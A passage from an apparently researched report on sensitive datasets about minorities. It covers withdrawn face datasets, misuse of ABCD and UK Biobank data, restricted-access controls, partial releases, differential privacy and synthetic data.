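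At least some researchers still openly use withdrawn datasets. *How Private is Private?* (2026), an October paper on hiding people's identity in pictures of faces, uses a dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M and another withdrawn dataset, MegaFace. It states that the licences permit this. But Microsoft's original licence for MS-Celeb-1M prohibited distributing derived versions, so it is doubtful that whoever released this one had the right to.

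### Why withdrawal fails, and what it still achieves

When a team takes a dataset off its website, anyone who downloaded it still has a copy and can post it elsewhere. Someone reposted MS-Celeb-1M less than two months after Microsoft withdrew it.

Derived datasets also remain online unless their own creators remove them. One version of DukeMTMC, cropped to show individual people, appeared 142 times in the whole sample, compared with 14 times for the original, so taking down the original did little to stop the most common use.

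Derived datasets can also be more dangerous to minorities than the originals. Of the 41 derived datasets and types of model that Peng and colleagues examined, seven added new labels, including gender in four cases and race or ethnicity in three. Pictures collected to recognise individuals can thus be used to train a program that sorts people by ethnicity. Adding labels takes much less work than collecting the pictures, so the original release helps even people with a different purpose.

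Once somebody has trained a model, they no longer need the pictures to use it. Of the 21 GitHub projects that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 were still available when Peng and colleagues checked. Only three repeated the dataset's original restriction to non-commercial research. Computer scientists are developing ways to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, but whoever holds the model has to apply them.

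Regulators can sometimes force a company to delete its models. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) describes a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission required Ever, a photo app company, to delete models it had developed from its users' pictures. That remedy works when a known company holds the models, but it would be much harder to apply to models that thousands of people have downloaded.

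Warnings often disappear along with the data. When Microsoft took down the MS-Celeb-1M website, it also took down the licence that prohibited redistribution. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* points out that people who make derived datasets may also leave out the original warnings. A researcher who finds one of these versions may not know that anything is wrong with it.

The creators of the two withdrawn datasets did little to tell users about the withdrawals, and neither team asked people to stop using the data. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of the creators of DukeMTMC apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's ethics rules, but the notice did not appear on the dataset's website. A student who needed DukeMTMC for a thesis asked on Reddit whether anyone still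 had a copy, and another user asked for an alternative source despite knowing about the privacy investigation. Retracted papers have a similar problem. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for retracted papers in one AI training collection and found about a third of them, and the collection usually contained no mention of the retraction.

Withdrawal still makes the data harder to find, which matters most when few people have copies. Ricanek's team had recorded requests from 16 researchers and had a form from each. In an afternoon, it could have closed the Dropbox folder and emailed all 16, telling them not to pass the videos on. This might not have recovered every copy, but it would have ended the public exposure years earlier. A small-time harasser who learned of the dataset in 2020 would then have had to persuade a researcher to share it.

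Retracting a widely copied dataset mainly affects researchers who care about their reputation. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that CVPR and ICCV, two leading computer vision conferences, now caution authors against using retracted data. Reviewers can enforce such a rule, but it will not stop a police force that already has the data and does not need to publish.

### Should auditors keep access?

Removing a dataset can also prevent outsiders from finding out what was wrong with it. Peng and colleagues quote Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who criticised the racist and misogynistic labels in ImageNet, a large image collection. Crawford and Paglen argue that if everyday systems rely on a dataset, researchers need to be able to study it after it disappears. The HRT case partly supports them, because the open folder that exposed 38 people also let the auditors prove that Ricanek's team had stored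 whole videos.

Luccioni and colleagues suggest keeping a copy of a withdrawn dataset for approved researchers only. In their invented example, a laboratory withdraws six million pictures of faces and allows its remaining copy to be used for work such as auditing, but not for training face-recognition programs. This is a sensible compromise for a dataset that companies have built into their products. However, the laboratory would decide who may investigate its own mistakes, so it would be better for an independent archive to control access.

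The case for keeping a copy is much weaker for a small dataset about an endangered group. Most of what Keyes and Austin learned about consent and sharing came from emails and request forms. An archive could keep those and delete the videos, perhaps after an independent auditor records what the videos contain. The people in the videos should have a say, since they bear the risk of another leak.

### Deprecation notices and long-term stewards

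Luccioni and colleagues want creators who withdraw a dataset to publish a standard report. It would give the reasons, explain how they will limit further use, set a timetable, allow appeals and list who may still have access. It would also include instructions for authors and conferences on checking that new papers do not use the data. A permanent identifier would lead readers to the report even after the data were gone, and an established conference or professional body would keep a central list of withdrawn datasets.

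These notices would help researchers who use withdrawn data by accident. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there was still no standard process two years after the proposal. It recommends that websites hosting datasets show the report where people used to download the data, which seems the best way to reach someone following an old link.

Even a clear notice may not stop people from using a dataset. In 2020, the creators of Tiny Images, an image collection with many offensive labels, publicly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Luccioni and colleagues found in 2022 that it was still widely shared and used. They did not compare its use before and after the request, so the notice may have had some effect.

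A standard report could make matters worse for a minority. In the invented example, the laboratory leaves the pictures online for 30 days after announcing their removal, which would warn hostile users and give them time to download copies. Luccioni and colleagues accept that urgent cases may need a faster timetable. If data could expose people, a team should close access first and hear appeals afterwards. A public list of withdrawn datasets could also help someone looking for dangerous data, so it should not link to surviving copies or describe them in enough detail to make them easy to find.

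Deprecation reports written by a dataset's creators are only as reliable as the creators. Luccioni and colleagues' summary of the HRT dataset, published shortly before the audit, repeats Ricanek's statement that the dataset contained only links. If he had filed a deprecation report, he might well have made the same statement there. An outside body should therefore be able to check these reports and add corrections.

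Some creators will have left or lost interest by the time a problem appears. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations issue deprecation notices themselves, provided they are open about their reasons. This would help with abandoned datasets, but it would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

Peng and colleagues prefer stewardship, in which someone looks after the dataset from its release onwards. The steward would watch for misuse, update the licence, control access where the risk is high, and set rules for derived versions. This could prevent some problems that people would otherwise only learn about from a notice. The "zombie datasets" described in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) are another reason for continuing care, because they persist inside other datasets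 after their creators withdraw them.

Maintaining a dataset after release is difficult to fund. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that creating datasets already brought little recognition, and that a duty to maintain them might discourage people from making them. A doctoral student cannot promise to answer emails about a dataset for twenty years, but an institution that hosts many datasets could employ people to do it. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* suggests such a role for a proposed US computing and data service for academics. The institution would need a current list of everyone with a copy, which is impossible to keep once anyone can download the data anonymously.

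## Does restricted access keep data from misuse?

A data holder that shares only with approved users can record who receives the data, which is impossible with anonymous downloading, and can sign a contract with each user's institution. Two large health studies relied on this system, and in 2026 both had to explain how people they had never approved obtained their data. In one case, a group used American children's records to argue that Black people are less intelligent. In the other, sellers offered British volunteers' health records on a Chinese shopping site.

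### The usual chain of controls

Data holders do not expect any one control to be enough, so they use several in a row.

| Step | What happens | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The researcher describes the project and the data it needs | Requests with no clear purpose |
| Check of the user | Staff confirm the applicant's identity, employer and record | Impostors and people whom no institution answers for |
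| Check of the purpose | A committee compares the project with what participants agreed to | Uses that participants never accepted |
| Data use agreement | The institution signs a contract that limits use and forbids sharing | Passing the data on, and later disputes about what the rules were |
| Secure research environment | Users analyse the data on the holder's system instead of downloading them | Copies that nobody can trace or delete |
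| Output check | A person or program inspects each file before it leaves the system | Individual records leaving with the results |
| Sanctions | The holder ends access and informs the employer | Repeated violations |

Many British data holders organise these steps under the Five Safes framework, which covers safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. "Safe data" means the holder de-identifies the records before anyone sees them.

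Some data holders let approved users download the data. Others keep the data in a secure research environment, where they can end a user's access by closing their account.

### The ABCD Study

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study began in 2015 and has followed more than 11,000 American children with brain scans, tests and DNA samples. The NIH gives the data only to tenure-track professors and senior scientists whose institutions vouch for them. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, describes how a group of fringe researchers got past these checks.

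The group worked through Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University. In 2018 he applied for data from a separate study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia, telling the NIH he was studying differences between men and women. In emails that came out in a later lawsuit, John Fuerst, a graduate student, had recommended this topic as "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing the intelligence of races. The group believed the NIH would refuse an honest request. Another member, Emil Kirkegaard, who had earlier posted the OkCupid profiles, suggested misleading proposals for further datasets. Pesta denies misleading the NIH.

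In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and a fourth author published a paper on the Philadelphia children in a journal that Pesta edited. The paper claimed that among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry were more intelligent, and that genes were probably the reason. Within a month, the NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the data and opened an investigation. But about a year later, while still investigating him, the NIH approved his request for the ABCD data. It did not answer when McIntire asked why.

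In 2021 the NIH accused Pesta of misconduct with the Philadelphia data and barred him from its repositories for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever issued. Cleveland State fired him the next year. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed the data but could not say for certain whether Fuerst had made a copy.

McIntire counts at least 16 papers that the group produced with the children's data. Some rank ethnic groups by IQ, and some suggest that Black people earn less because they are less intelligent. Other geneticists have rejected the work. The Philadelphia data recorded the parents' education but not family income, so the group could not rule out poverty as an explanation. A 2023 paper ranked ethnic groups using samples as small as 17 children. Social media posts drawing on the papers have had millions of views, and chatbots have cited some of them when users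 asked about race and intelligence.

The group wanted only averages, so it did not need to re-identify any child. The papers stigmatised Black people in general, nearly all of whom had not taken part in either study.

In *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, the scientists who run the ABCD Study objected to the charge that they had failed to keep the data safe. They wrote that no confidential information had leaked and that the data were available only to researchers who submitted proposals and signed strict agreements. Pesta had given the NIH misleading information, used the data for purposes he had not declared and shared them with an unauthorised person.

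They also wrote that The New York Times had credited Pesta with 16 articles using ABCD data, when he had published none. McIntire's article attributes the 16 papers to the group as a whole and reports that Pesta had published nothing from the data when the NIH suspended him. The two accounts therefore differ less on this point than the correction suggests.

The study's leaders had decided not to tell the families. They reasoned that nobody had breached confidentiality, that much of the material had appeared on blogs and in obscure outlets, and that publicity would spread false claims. The last reason has some weight, but a private letter to the families would have added few people to an audience already in the millions. Several families told McIntire that they would never have joined if they had known the data could be used this way. The study team says it is now contacting families about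 what happened.

The NIH has since introduced a portal where users must complete training and pass a test. According to the ABCD Study's answers to families, applicants must also have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. Training helps people who might break the rules by accident, but Pesta's group knew the rules and planned how to get around them. The ban on people with a record of misuse might not have stopped Pesta either, because the NIH was still investigating him when it approved his second request. To block that request, the NIH would have had to freeze new approvals for anyone under investigation.

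Government records show at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which someone improperly released data from the NIH's genetic repositories, used them for unapproved purposes or left them open to theft. In one case, a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking a position at an American university. The NIH approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period, or less than one known incident per thousand approvals. The true rate is probably higher, because the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, found that the NIH lacks the resources to monitor all downloads properly and may be missing violations.

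### UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used it, according to Rocher and Morley's April 2026 editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*.

From 2012, the Biobank let approved researchers download de-identified records to their own computers, under a contract that required them to delete the files when the project ended. It opened a secure online platform to all approved researchers in 2021, and since mid-2024 it has required nearly all new projects to use it.

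In 2024 The Guardian reported that members of a race-science network had told an undercover reporter they had UK Biobank data. The Biobank had previously turned down Kirkegaard and his team because they were not genuine researchers. In a message to participants, it denied that the network had its data, saying that it had never approved any of the people named and that a search of the internet and dark web had found nothing. The people filmed had also mentioned a file type that the Biobank does not use. The Biobank concluded that they were most likely using published summary statistics, which anyone can download.

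The file type is a good reason to doubt the claim, but the other two points are weaker. Most of Pesta's collaborators never had approval either. A search that found nothing is also weak evidence, because the Biobank's monitoring missed data on open sale two years later. If the Biobank is right, the case shows another limit of restricted access, because a group that only wants to compare populations may be able to use published summaries.

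#### Accidental uploads

Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some UK Biobank users posted participants' data along with it. The Biobank told Digital Health that it first found such data in 2022 and had them removed immediately (*De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*). It says that the files contained no names or addresses and that, as far as it knows, nobody has identified a participant without that person's cooperation.

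Its critics think this understates the danger. Rocher and Morley write that the Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices, and that one file held millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people. The Guardian correctly identified one volunteer's record using two easily known facts. The Biobank points out that the volunteer had cooperated, but a relative or colleague may already know two such facts.

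The Biobank sends a notice only after it has failed to identify or reach the researcher, so it cannot quickly tell the right person to delete a file. The campaign group medConfidential concludes from this in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) that the Biobank does not know who its users are. That goes too far, since the Biobank may have a researcher's name and employer without knowing which account on a code-sharing site belongs to them. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* now requires researchers to register these accounts and to scan new code files before posting them.

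#### The April 2026 listings

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), staff then found more than 160 listings that mentioned the Biobank or similar studies. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 people.

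The Biobank traced the records to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, the hospital said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account and exported data. The secure platform blocked users from downloading the original files but let them export their results, and nobody checked those results for individual records.

Alibaba removed the listings, and the Biobank believes that no data from them were sold. But a contractor working for the Biobank obtained an extract of real participant data from one seller, so others may have too. The committee acknowledges that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals told it, which it had little opportunity to verify.

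The Biobank knowingly moved users onto the platform before the last control, an output check, was ready. It estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and in late 2024 it received a grant partly to develop an automated check.

Before the 2024 change, the Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download records. The committee also found that about 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Another 200 or so had exemptions that still let them download records.

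Of the committee's nine recommendations, the most important for access are to:

- check files before they leave the platform, so that no more individual records get out
- get old copies deleted and audit whether this has happened
- create a security team that looks for leaked data
- review how the Biobank approves researchers, and consider heavier sanctions
- commission research on re-identification, including what new AI models can do

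These are sensible, but the committee was not independent. Three of its five members sat on the Biobank's board, and one of those three chaired the committee that approves access. The other two were external members of another Biobank committee. The investigating committee did appoint an outside risk expert, who said that without the anonymous tip the Biobank might never have learned of the listings.

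The Biobank banned the institutions it held responsible. A member of parliament asked "is that it?" about this penalty in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). A ban hurts a hospital that relies on the data, but it affects a temporary employee who was never registered as a user much less.

Before the listings became public, Rocher and Morley had warned that leaks could make people withdraw their data, and that minority ethnic groups, who are already among the least willing to share, might be the most likely to leave. Medical tools would then work less well for those groups. By May 22, 158 of the about 425,000 participants the Biobank had contacted had confirmed that they were withdrawing, or fewer than one in 2,500. The total could hide a higher rate of withdrawal in a small group, and it doesn't include people who are put off joining future studies.

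### What restricted access costs honest researchers

After the listings, the Biobank closed its platform to everyone. On April 23 it emailed 28,582 researchers to say it expected to reopen in early May. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), the Biobank's chief executive, Collins, then announced a phased return from September, in which researchers could not download results at first. On October 22 he said an outside security firm had approved the platform but the government had not yet agreed to reopen it, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* advertises a briefing on the staged reopening for December 16.

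Researchers complained about missed or threatened thesis deadlines and about paying for access they could not use. Collins extended every project by six months. But for half a year, thousands of people who had done nothing wrong could not continue their own work on the platform or use it to check anyone else's. No one can switch off a published file this way, which is an advantage of open data for replication.

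Restricted access also favours established institutions. The NIH's rules exclude most graduate students and independent scholars unless a senior researcher applies on their behalf. The Biobank requires an institution to have a record of health research and charges users for access. These rules keep out some people who would misuse the data and some who would find mistakes in other people's work.

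A more political complaint is that gatekeepers reject legitimate research because they dislike the subject. The NIH discourages "stigmatizing research" that could promote negative stereotypes. *Don't Even Go There*, a 2022 City Journal article by James Lee, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, objected to how the agency applied this idea. Lee wrote that the NIH had denied him and his colleagues some of the data they wanted for studies of intelligence, education and health, though none of the studies compared races or sexes. In a 2024 law review article that McIntire quotes, Adam Candeub, now the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, likened the NIH's policy to the persecution of Galileo. He argued that a liberal society should support the search for truth however unsettling the result.

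Pesta has also presented himself as a victim of intolerance, and he sued Cleveland State for firing him. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the university had fired him for misconduct with restricted data, not for the content of his research. An appeals court agreed in November 2025. These rulings rebut Pesta's claim, but they don't address the complaint from Lee, who says he applied openly and was refused.

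A better reply to Candeub is that Galileo's work did not depend on anyone's medical records, whereas this research used DNA and brain scans that parents had let a study of child development collect from their children. A data holder that enforces the terms the parents agreed to is not suppressing an idea. Critics of the NIH's policy can fairly point out that it gave Pesta's group a reason to lie. But with no limit on what the data could be used for, the group could have got it honestly, and the families would have been just as upset.

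This reply doesn't justify every refusal. A study of education and health seems close to what many participants in medical research expect, so a data holder that rejects one should have to explain why. It would be fairer to ask whether a project fits the participants' consent and whether the data can answer its question than whether the result might offend. By that standard, the NIH could have challenged the group's Philadelphia project on scientific grounds, because the data included so little about the children's circumstances. Written reasons, a right of appeal and a published count of refusals would let outsiders judge whether the data holder is fair.

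Minorities should not rely too much on a purpose check either, because whoever controls it can change the criteria. Within weeks of President Trump taking office in 2025, the NIH removed the references to skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research for one large genetic database.

#### "Available on request"

Many researchers restrict access informally by keeping the data themselves and stating in their paper that they will share them on request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested this promise in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022). They requested data from researchers who had said in about 1,800 biomedical papers that they were willing to share. Only about 7 percent provided the data, and most never replied.

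Some of those who refused may have had good reasons, such as consent forms that did not allow sharing. But an author who has moved on to other work has little to gain from answering a stranger, and may prefer that nobody look for errors. Authors are also poorly placed to investigate who is asking. Ricanek's team, for example, approved every recorded request for its videos of transgender people. Leaving the decision to the author can therefore block honest checking or expose participants. An archive with published criteria and paid staff should be better at preventing both.

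### Which controls would have changed the outcome?

A secure research environment would probably have prevented much of the harm in the ABCD case. Pesta had published nothing from the ABCD data when the NIH suspended him in 2021, but his collaborators kept producing papers about the children, including the 2023 ranking. If the records had stayed on the NIH's computers, closing his account would have ended the group's access. Pesta also uploaded the Philadelphia children's genetic data, without permission, to a foreign laboratory's website to predict their skin colour. Uploading the data from a secure environment would have been much harder.

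UK Biobank had a secure environment and still lost records, so the output check is essential too. Without it, a secure environment depends on users' honesty much as a download does. But an output check would not have stopped the race papers, because it is meant to catch individual records, and a table of average test scores by ethnic group contains none.

Only checking researchers' purpose can stop that kind of misuse, and both cases suggest that the checks have to continue after approval. The Biobank already compares researchers' publications with what they applied to do. The NIH spotted the mismatch in Pesta's first paper within weeks, but still approved his next request.

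Data use agreements did less to prevent misuse than their strict wording suggests. They gave the NIH and the Biobank clear grounds to act, and they ended Pesta's career. But contracts mainly restrain people who have signed them and have something to lose. Fuerst and Kirkegaard had no NIH access to lose, and carried on. An agreement works best when it makes the institution responsible for everyone who might use its researchers' accounts, because the institution will want data again.

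Outsiders reported both cases. An anonymous researcher told the Biobank about the listings, and the geneticist Kevin Bird complained to the NIH about Pesta. A public address for reporting misuse costs almost nothing and may uncover more cases than expensive monitoring.

Most teams with data on a minority are better placed than these two studies because they have far fewer users. The Biobank would need 80 people to inspect its outputs by hand, but an archive that approves ten projects a year could probably do it with one trained person working part-time. It could also phone each applicant's department, which would expose most invented jobs. For records that could get someone arrested or attacked, the evidence favours a secure environment with output checks from the first day, and no downloads before it is ready.

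Restricted access still depends on the data holder's judgement of people, because an approved user with a plausible project can publish averages that stigmatise a group. The holder can reduce that risk by giving each project only the variables it needs. A researcher studying sleep does not need to know which children are Black unless the question concerns race, and anyone who later asks for that variable has to explain why.

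## What can be released short of everything, and how should a team choose?

Restricted access limits who receives the data. A team can also limit what it releases, and can make separate choices for its data, trained model, code and findings. Most of these options protect people by withholding part of the work, which also hides that part from critics.

| Release | What others can still check | What a hostile user gains | Known weakness |
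|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, open to all | Nearly everything, including the labels | The records, and material for training a classifier | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Full data, restricted access | Nearly everything, for approved users | Little, unless they get past the checks | Approved users can still misuse or leak the data |
| Extracted features (word counts or other numbers calculated from each record) | Whether a model trained on them scores as reported | Training material, and sometimes a way back to the person | Someone who has the original posts can match them to the features |
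| Code only | Whether the analysis contains mistakes | A recipe, or a working tool if a public AI model does the labelling | Nobody can rerun the results without data |
| Summary statistics | Whether the conclusions fit the figures | Averages that stigmatise, or local counts that help plan an attack | Errors in the records stay hidden |
| Synthetic data (invented records that imitate real ones) | Whether the code runs, and rough patterns | The group's typical patterns | Unusual real records may reappear |
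| Model behind an interface | How the model behaves on new cases | A label for each person they ask about | Users can train a copy on the answers |
| Nothing beyond the paper | The reasoning | The knowledge that it can be done | Mistakes survive, and other teams collect the data again |

### Features and code

Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, collected 1,851 tweets with pictures from 173 young people in Chicago who had hinted online at ties to a gang. They trained programs to detect aggression, grief and drug use, to help outreach workers notice quarrels that might turn violent. They decided not to release the tweets because these young people of colour were "already vulnerable to surveillance and criminalization by law enforcement". They had asked for consent, but nobody replied. They promised to share only features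 of the text and images, so that other researchers could continue the work.

Such features can reveal who wrote a tweet. The researchers' features included the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in each tweet. Because tweets are short, a reader could often chain the pairs together. For example, "miss my", "my brother" and "brother every" give "miss my brother every", and a search for that phrase might lead to the account. A police department that had already saved the tweets would not need to reconstruct them. It could run the same feature-extraction code on its copies, look for identical rows in the released data, and learn which teenagers the researchers had labelled aggressive.

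The team also used long lists of numbers produced by a neural network. These are harder to read, but matching also works on them if someone has the network, and programs can sometimes turn them back into something close to the original text. Sharing features only with approved users would be safer, at least when the features include word pairs.

The paper's description of its method may reveal more than the features do. It names a young woman who had died and explains how the team worked outwards from her Twitter contacts to find the other accounts. Someone could follow the same steps and build a similar list. The team could have given her name to the journal's reviewers and left it out of the paper.

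Withholding the tweets also made the labels hard to check. The "aggressive" label most needs checking because it is the most likely to get a teenager into trouble. At least one annotator marked 457 tweets as aggressive, but a majority did so for only 185. The team asked people from violence prevention programmes in the city to help decide what the tweets meant. An outsider with only the features can retrain the model but can't tell whether an apparent threat was really a song lyric.

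Chapagain, Cascalheira and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Minority Stress Detection with Transformers*, released their code but not their data. They trained models to recognise Reddit posts that show minority stress, the strain of living with prejudice, which includes the effort of hiding one's sexuality. They restricted the posts because the writers had not given informed consent and might not expect researchers to analyse what they had shared at vulnerable moments. Qualified scientists can ask them for the data. However, they describe the two collections they used, of 12,645 and 5,789 posts, as publicly available. If other people can get the same posts from the original collectors, this restriction blocks only one way of obtaining them. A team that reuses data should ask the original collectors to restrict access too.

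Their results show that the labelled posts would have helped a hostile user at the time. In January 2025 they gave ChatGPT ten examples and asked it which of 869 posts showed minority stress. It classified 79.6 percent correctly, but answering "no" every time would have scored 78.6 percent. It found only 27 of the 186 posts that did show minority stress. Models trained on the labelled posts did considerably better, so withholding the posts made sense. Current chatbots are probably much better at this, so a team making the same decision today would have to repeat the test.

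Code can reveal more when a public AI model does the classifying. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (Gunturi, Mun and colleagues, 2026) studied counter-stories, the personal stories people tell to rebut a stereotype. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written instructions for recognising these stories, to find 1,312 of them on Reddit. They withheld the raw text, the usernames and the pairing of each story with the post it answered. Researchers can request the labelled data, and the team reviews their planned use. Anyone can download the code and the codebook, which defines each label.

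Gunturi and colleagues warn that people could misuse a detector like theirs "to locate, monitor, or suppress resistance by marginalized communities". The warning does not prevent that misuse, and they released what someone would need to build the detector. It consists only of instructions and a public model, whereas Chapagain and colleagues' code is of little use without labelled posts. In a test, Gunturi and colleagues' detector agreed with the majority of human annotators on 86 percent of the comments.

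Their decision is still defensible because a hostile user could write similar instructions in an afternoon, and critics need the codebook to dispute the labels. But a team should not assume that releasing only code is cautious when the code is mainly instructions for a chatbot.

### Summaries, surveys and quotations

*A cross-cultural dataset on the structure of social networks* (Power, Redhead and colleagues, 2026) maps which households lend each other money, goods and help in 50 rural communities in 29 countries. The team published its code and summary tables but not the networks, because the researchers in each place had made different promises about privacy and a network can identify people even without names. Half of the communities have about 60 households or fewer, so a neighbour might recognise the shopkeeper as the household with the most borrowers and then work out who the others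 are. In a village with a persecuted minority, the network could show who was helping them.

Other researchers can use the summaries to compare communities, but not to test how the team built the networks. When one household said it would borrow money from another, the two households' answers agreed only 13 percent of the time on average. The method for combining conflicting answers could therefore change the results considerably, and nobody can try another method using the summary tables. The supplement also contains a diagram of every network. If readers can trace the lines in a small network, they can recover much of what the team withheld.

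Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, asked 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. They withheld the full survey data because someone could use research on marginalised people against them. The survey's small size is a more specific reason to withhold the data. Only one participant was over 54, and several ethnic groups had a single member, so a participant's full set of answers could easily identify them.

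The researchers could probably have released some of their data. They estimate that LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, but the uncertainty ranges from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, and the comparison group had only 13 people. Other statisticians might reasonably want to analyse this differently. A file with each person's answers about the 15 situations, and one column for whether the person is LGBTQ+, would let them do so without revealing age, ethnicity or gender.

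Publishing quotations is also a small data release. Hobbs and colleagues removed identifying details but labelled quotations with participant numbers, so a reader can collect all the quotations from one person. Quotations from public posts are riskier, because anyone can search for the exact words. Zhou and Zhou (2026) faced this risk in *Making Sense of Audience Change*, a study of arguments about male newcomers on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, so they translated the comments into English, paraphrased them lightly, and kept the original wording private. Readers can still follow the argument without the exact phrasing.

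This kind of trimming is still necessary when access to the data is limited. Zaghouani, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Audience Engagement with Arabic Women's Social Empowerment and Wellbeing*, offer 252,487 public Facebook posts to researchers on request. They keep each page's name and username and a link to each post so that others can reproduce the work. Some of the 51,660 pages belong to individual activists, so a careless recipient could leak a list of people who campaign for women's rights. Replacing the names and links with random numbers, and removing the pages' descriptions, would still let researchers study how audiences react, although someone could trace the pages from the wording of the posts.

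### What differential privacy protects

Summary statistics can expose a participant when someone compares two releases. Suppose a clinic reports that 41 of its 200 patients are transgender, and a month later that 40 of its 199 patients are. Anyone who knows which patient left in between can work out that the patient is transgender.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding carefully chosen random noise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure M that produces the published result is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

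Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The team chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. At zero, the result would not depend on the data at all, while at 1.1, the change could make a result at most about three times as likely.

One way to achieve this is to add the noise to each answer. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 transgender people whether they have bought hormones illegally. Each person secretly draws one of four cards. Three of the cards tell them to answer truthfully, and the fourth tells them to give the opposite answer. Someone who has bought hormones illegally says yes 75 percent of the time, and someone who hasn't says yes 25 percent of the time, so a yes is only three times as likely from a buyer as from a non-buyer. If the police already thought there was a 30 percent chance that a participant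 had bought hormones illegally, seeing a yes would raise this to 56 percent, and the participant could say the card had told them to give a false answer.

The researchers can still estimate the total. If 300 of the 1,000 participants have bought hormones illegally, the researchers should expect 0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 700 = 400 yeses. They can work backwards from the share of yeses to the true share: (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 30 percent. The noise in the answers typically shifts this estimate by two or three percentage points. If participants trust the team with their real answers, the team can instead add noise once, to the total. With the same ε, the published count would be within three of the true 300 about 96 percent of the time.

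Readers of either result can't learn much about any one participant, but they do learn that about 30 percent of the participants have bought hormones illegally. The police might treat that as a reason to search any transgender person they stop, including people who didn't take the survey.

A classifier trained with differential privacy can still identify transgender people who weren't in its training data. If a phrase is five times as common in transgender people's posts as in other people's, removing one user's posts barely changes that ratio, so the classifier can still learn from it.

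The protection also depends on what the team counts as one record. If it protects each post with a factor of 3 and someone wrote 15 posts, the guarantee for that person is a factor of 3 to the 15th power, or more than 14 million, which is no protection. The factors also multiply when the team publishes separate results from the same data. Noise that hardly affects a count of 300 can swamp a count of 4. That may keep a village safe from a raid, but it also makes discrimination against a very small minority harder to measure.

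### What synthetic data can leak

To make synthetic data, a team trains a program on real records and has it invent new ones. A program that fits the real data too closely may reproduce some of the real records. If the original file contains one 58-year-old Tibetan midwife with HIV, her record may reappear in the synthetic file, and her colleagues would recognise her. The team can look for synthetic records that nearly match real ones, but finding none does not prove the file is safe. Training the program with differential privacy puts a firmer limit on how much any one person's record can affect the synthetic data.

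Synthetic data can expose a group even when they copy no real person. Invented posts that imitate transgender writers well would be useful for training a classifier to find transgender writers, and the danger would increase as the posts became more realistic.

Synthetic data are also poor evidence for a finding, because the program that generated them may have missed the relationship another researcher wants to test. They are more useful for writing and debugging code. An outside researcher can write an analysis using the synthetic file and send it to the data holder, who runs it on the real records and returns the totals.

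### Published decision aids

Several guides try to help researchers think about misuse. *Thorny Roses* (2023) proposes eight questions for people who work on language technology. One is whether they have stated the intended use of what they made. Four cover whether someone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to oppress people or to manipulate them. The other three are whether they used the available resources to limit misuse, whether they had training on the subject, and whether an ethics board approved the work with misuse in mind.

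The questions may prompt people to consider misuse when they otherwise never would. In the survey behind the checklist, 31.8 percent of respondents said they did nothing to prevent misuse. But the answer to the question about oppression is "yes" for almost any research on a minority, and the checklist has no guidance on what to do next. It also has no questions about how much the release would add to existing tools, who would benefit, or whether a smaller release would be enough. *Thorny Roses* calls checklists a starting point.

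*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, is better on uplift. It asks researchers to concentrate on the "marginal capability increase" from their work and to report how much computing they used, which indicates what a hostile user would have to spend to build something similar. It recommends that research leaders discuss risks while a project is still an idea, seek the views of vulnerable communities, and praise colleagues who point out dangers. It also recommends that conferences set up a separate review for risky papers.

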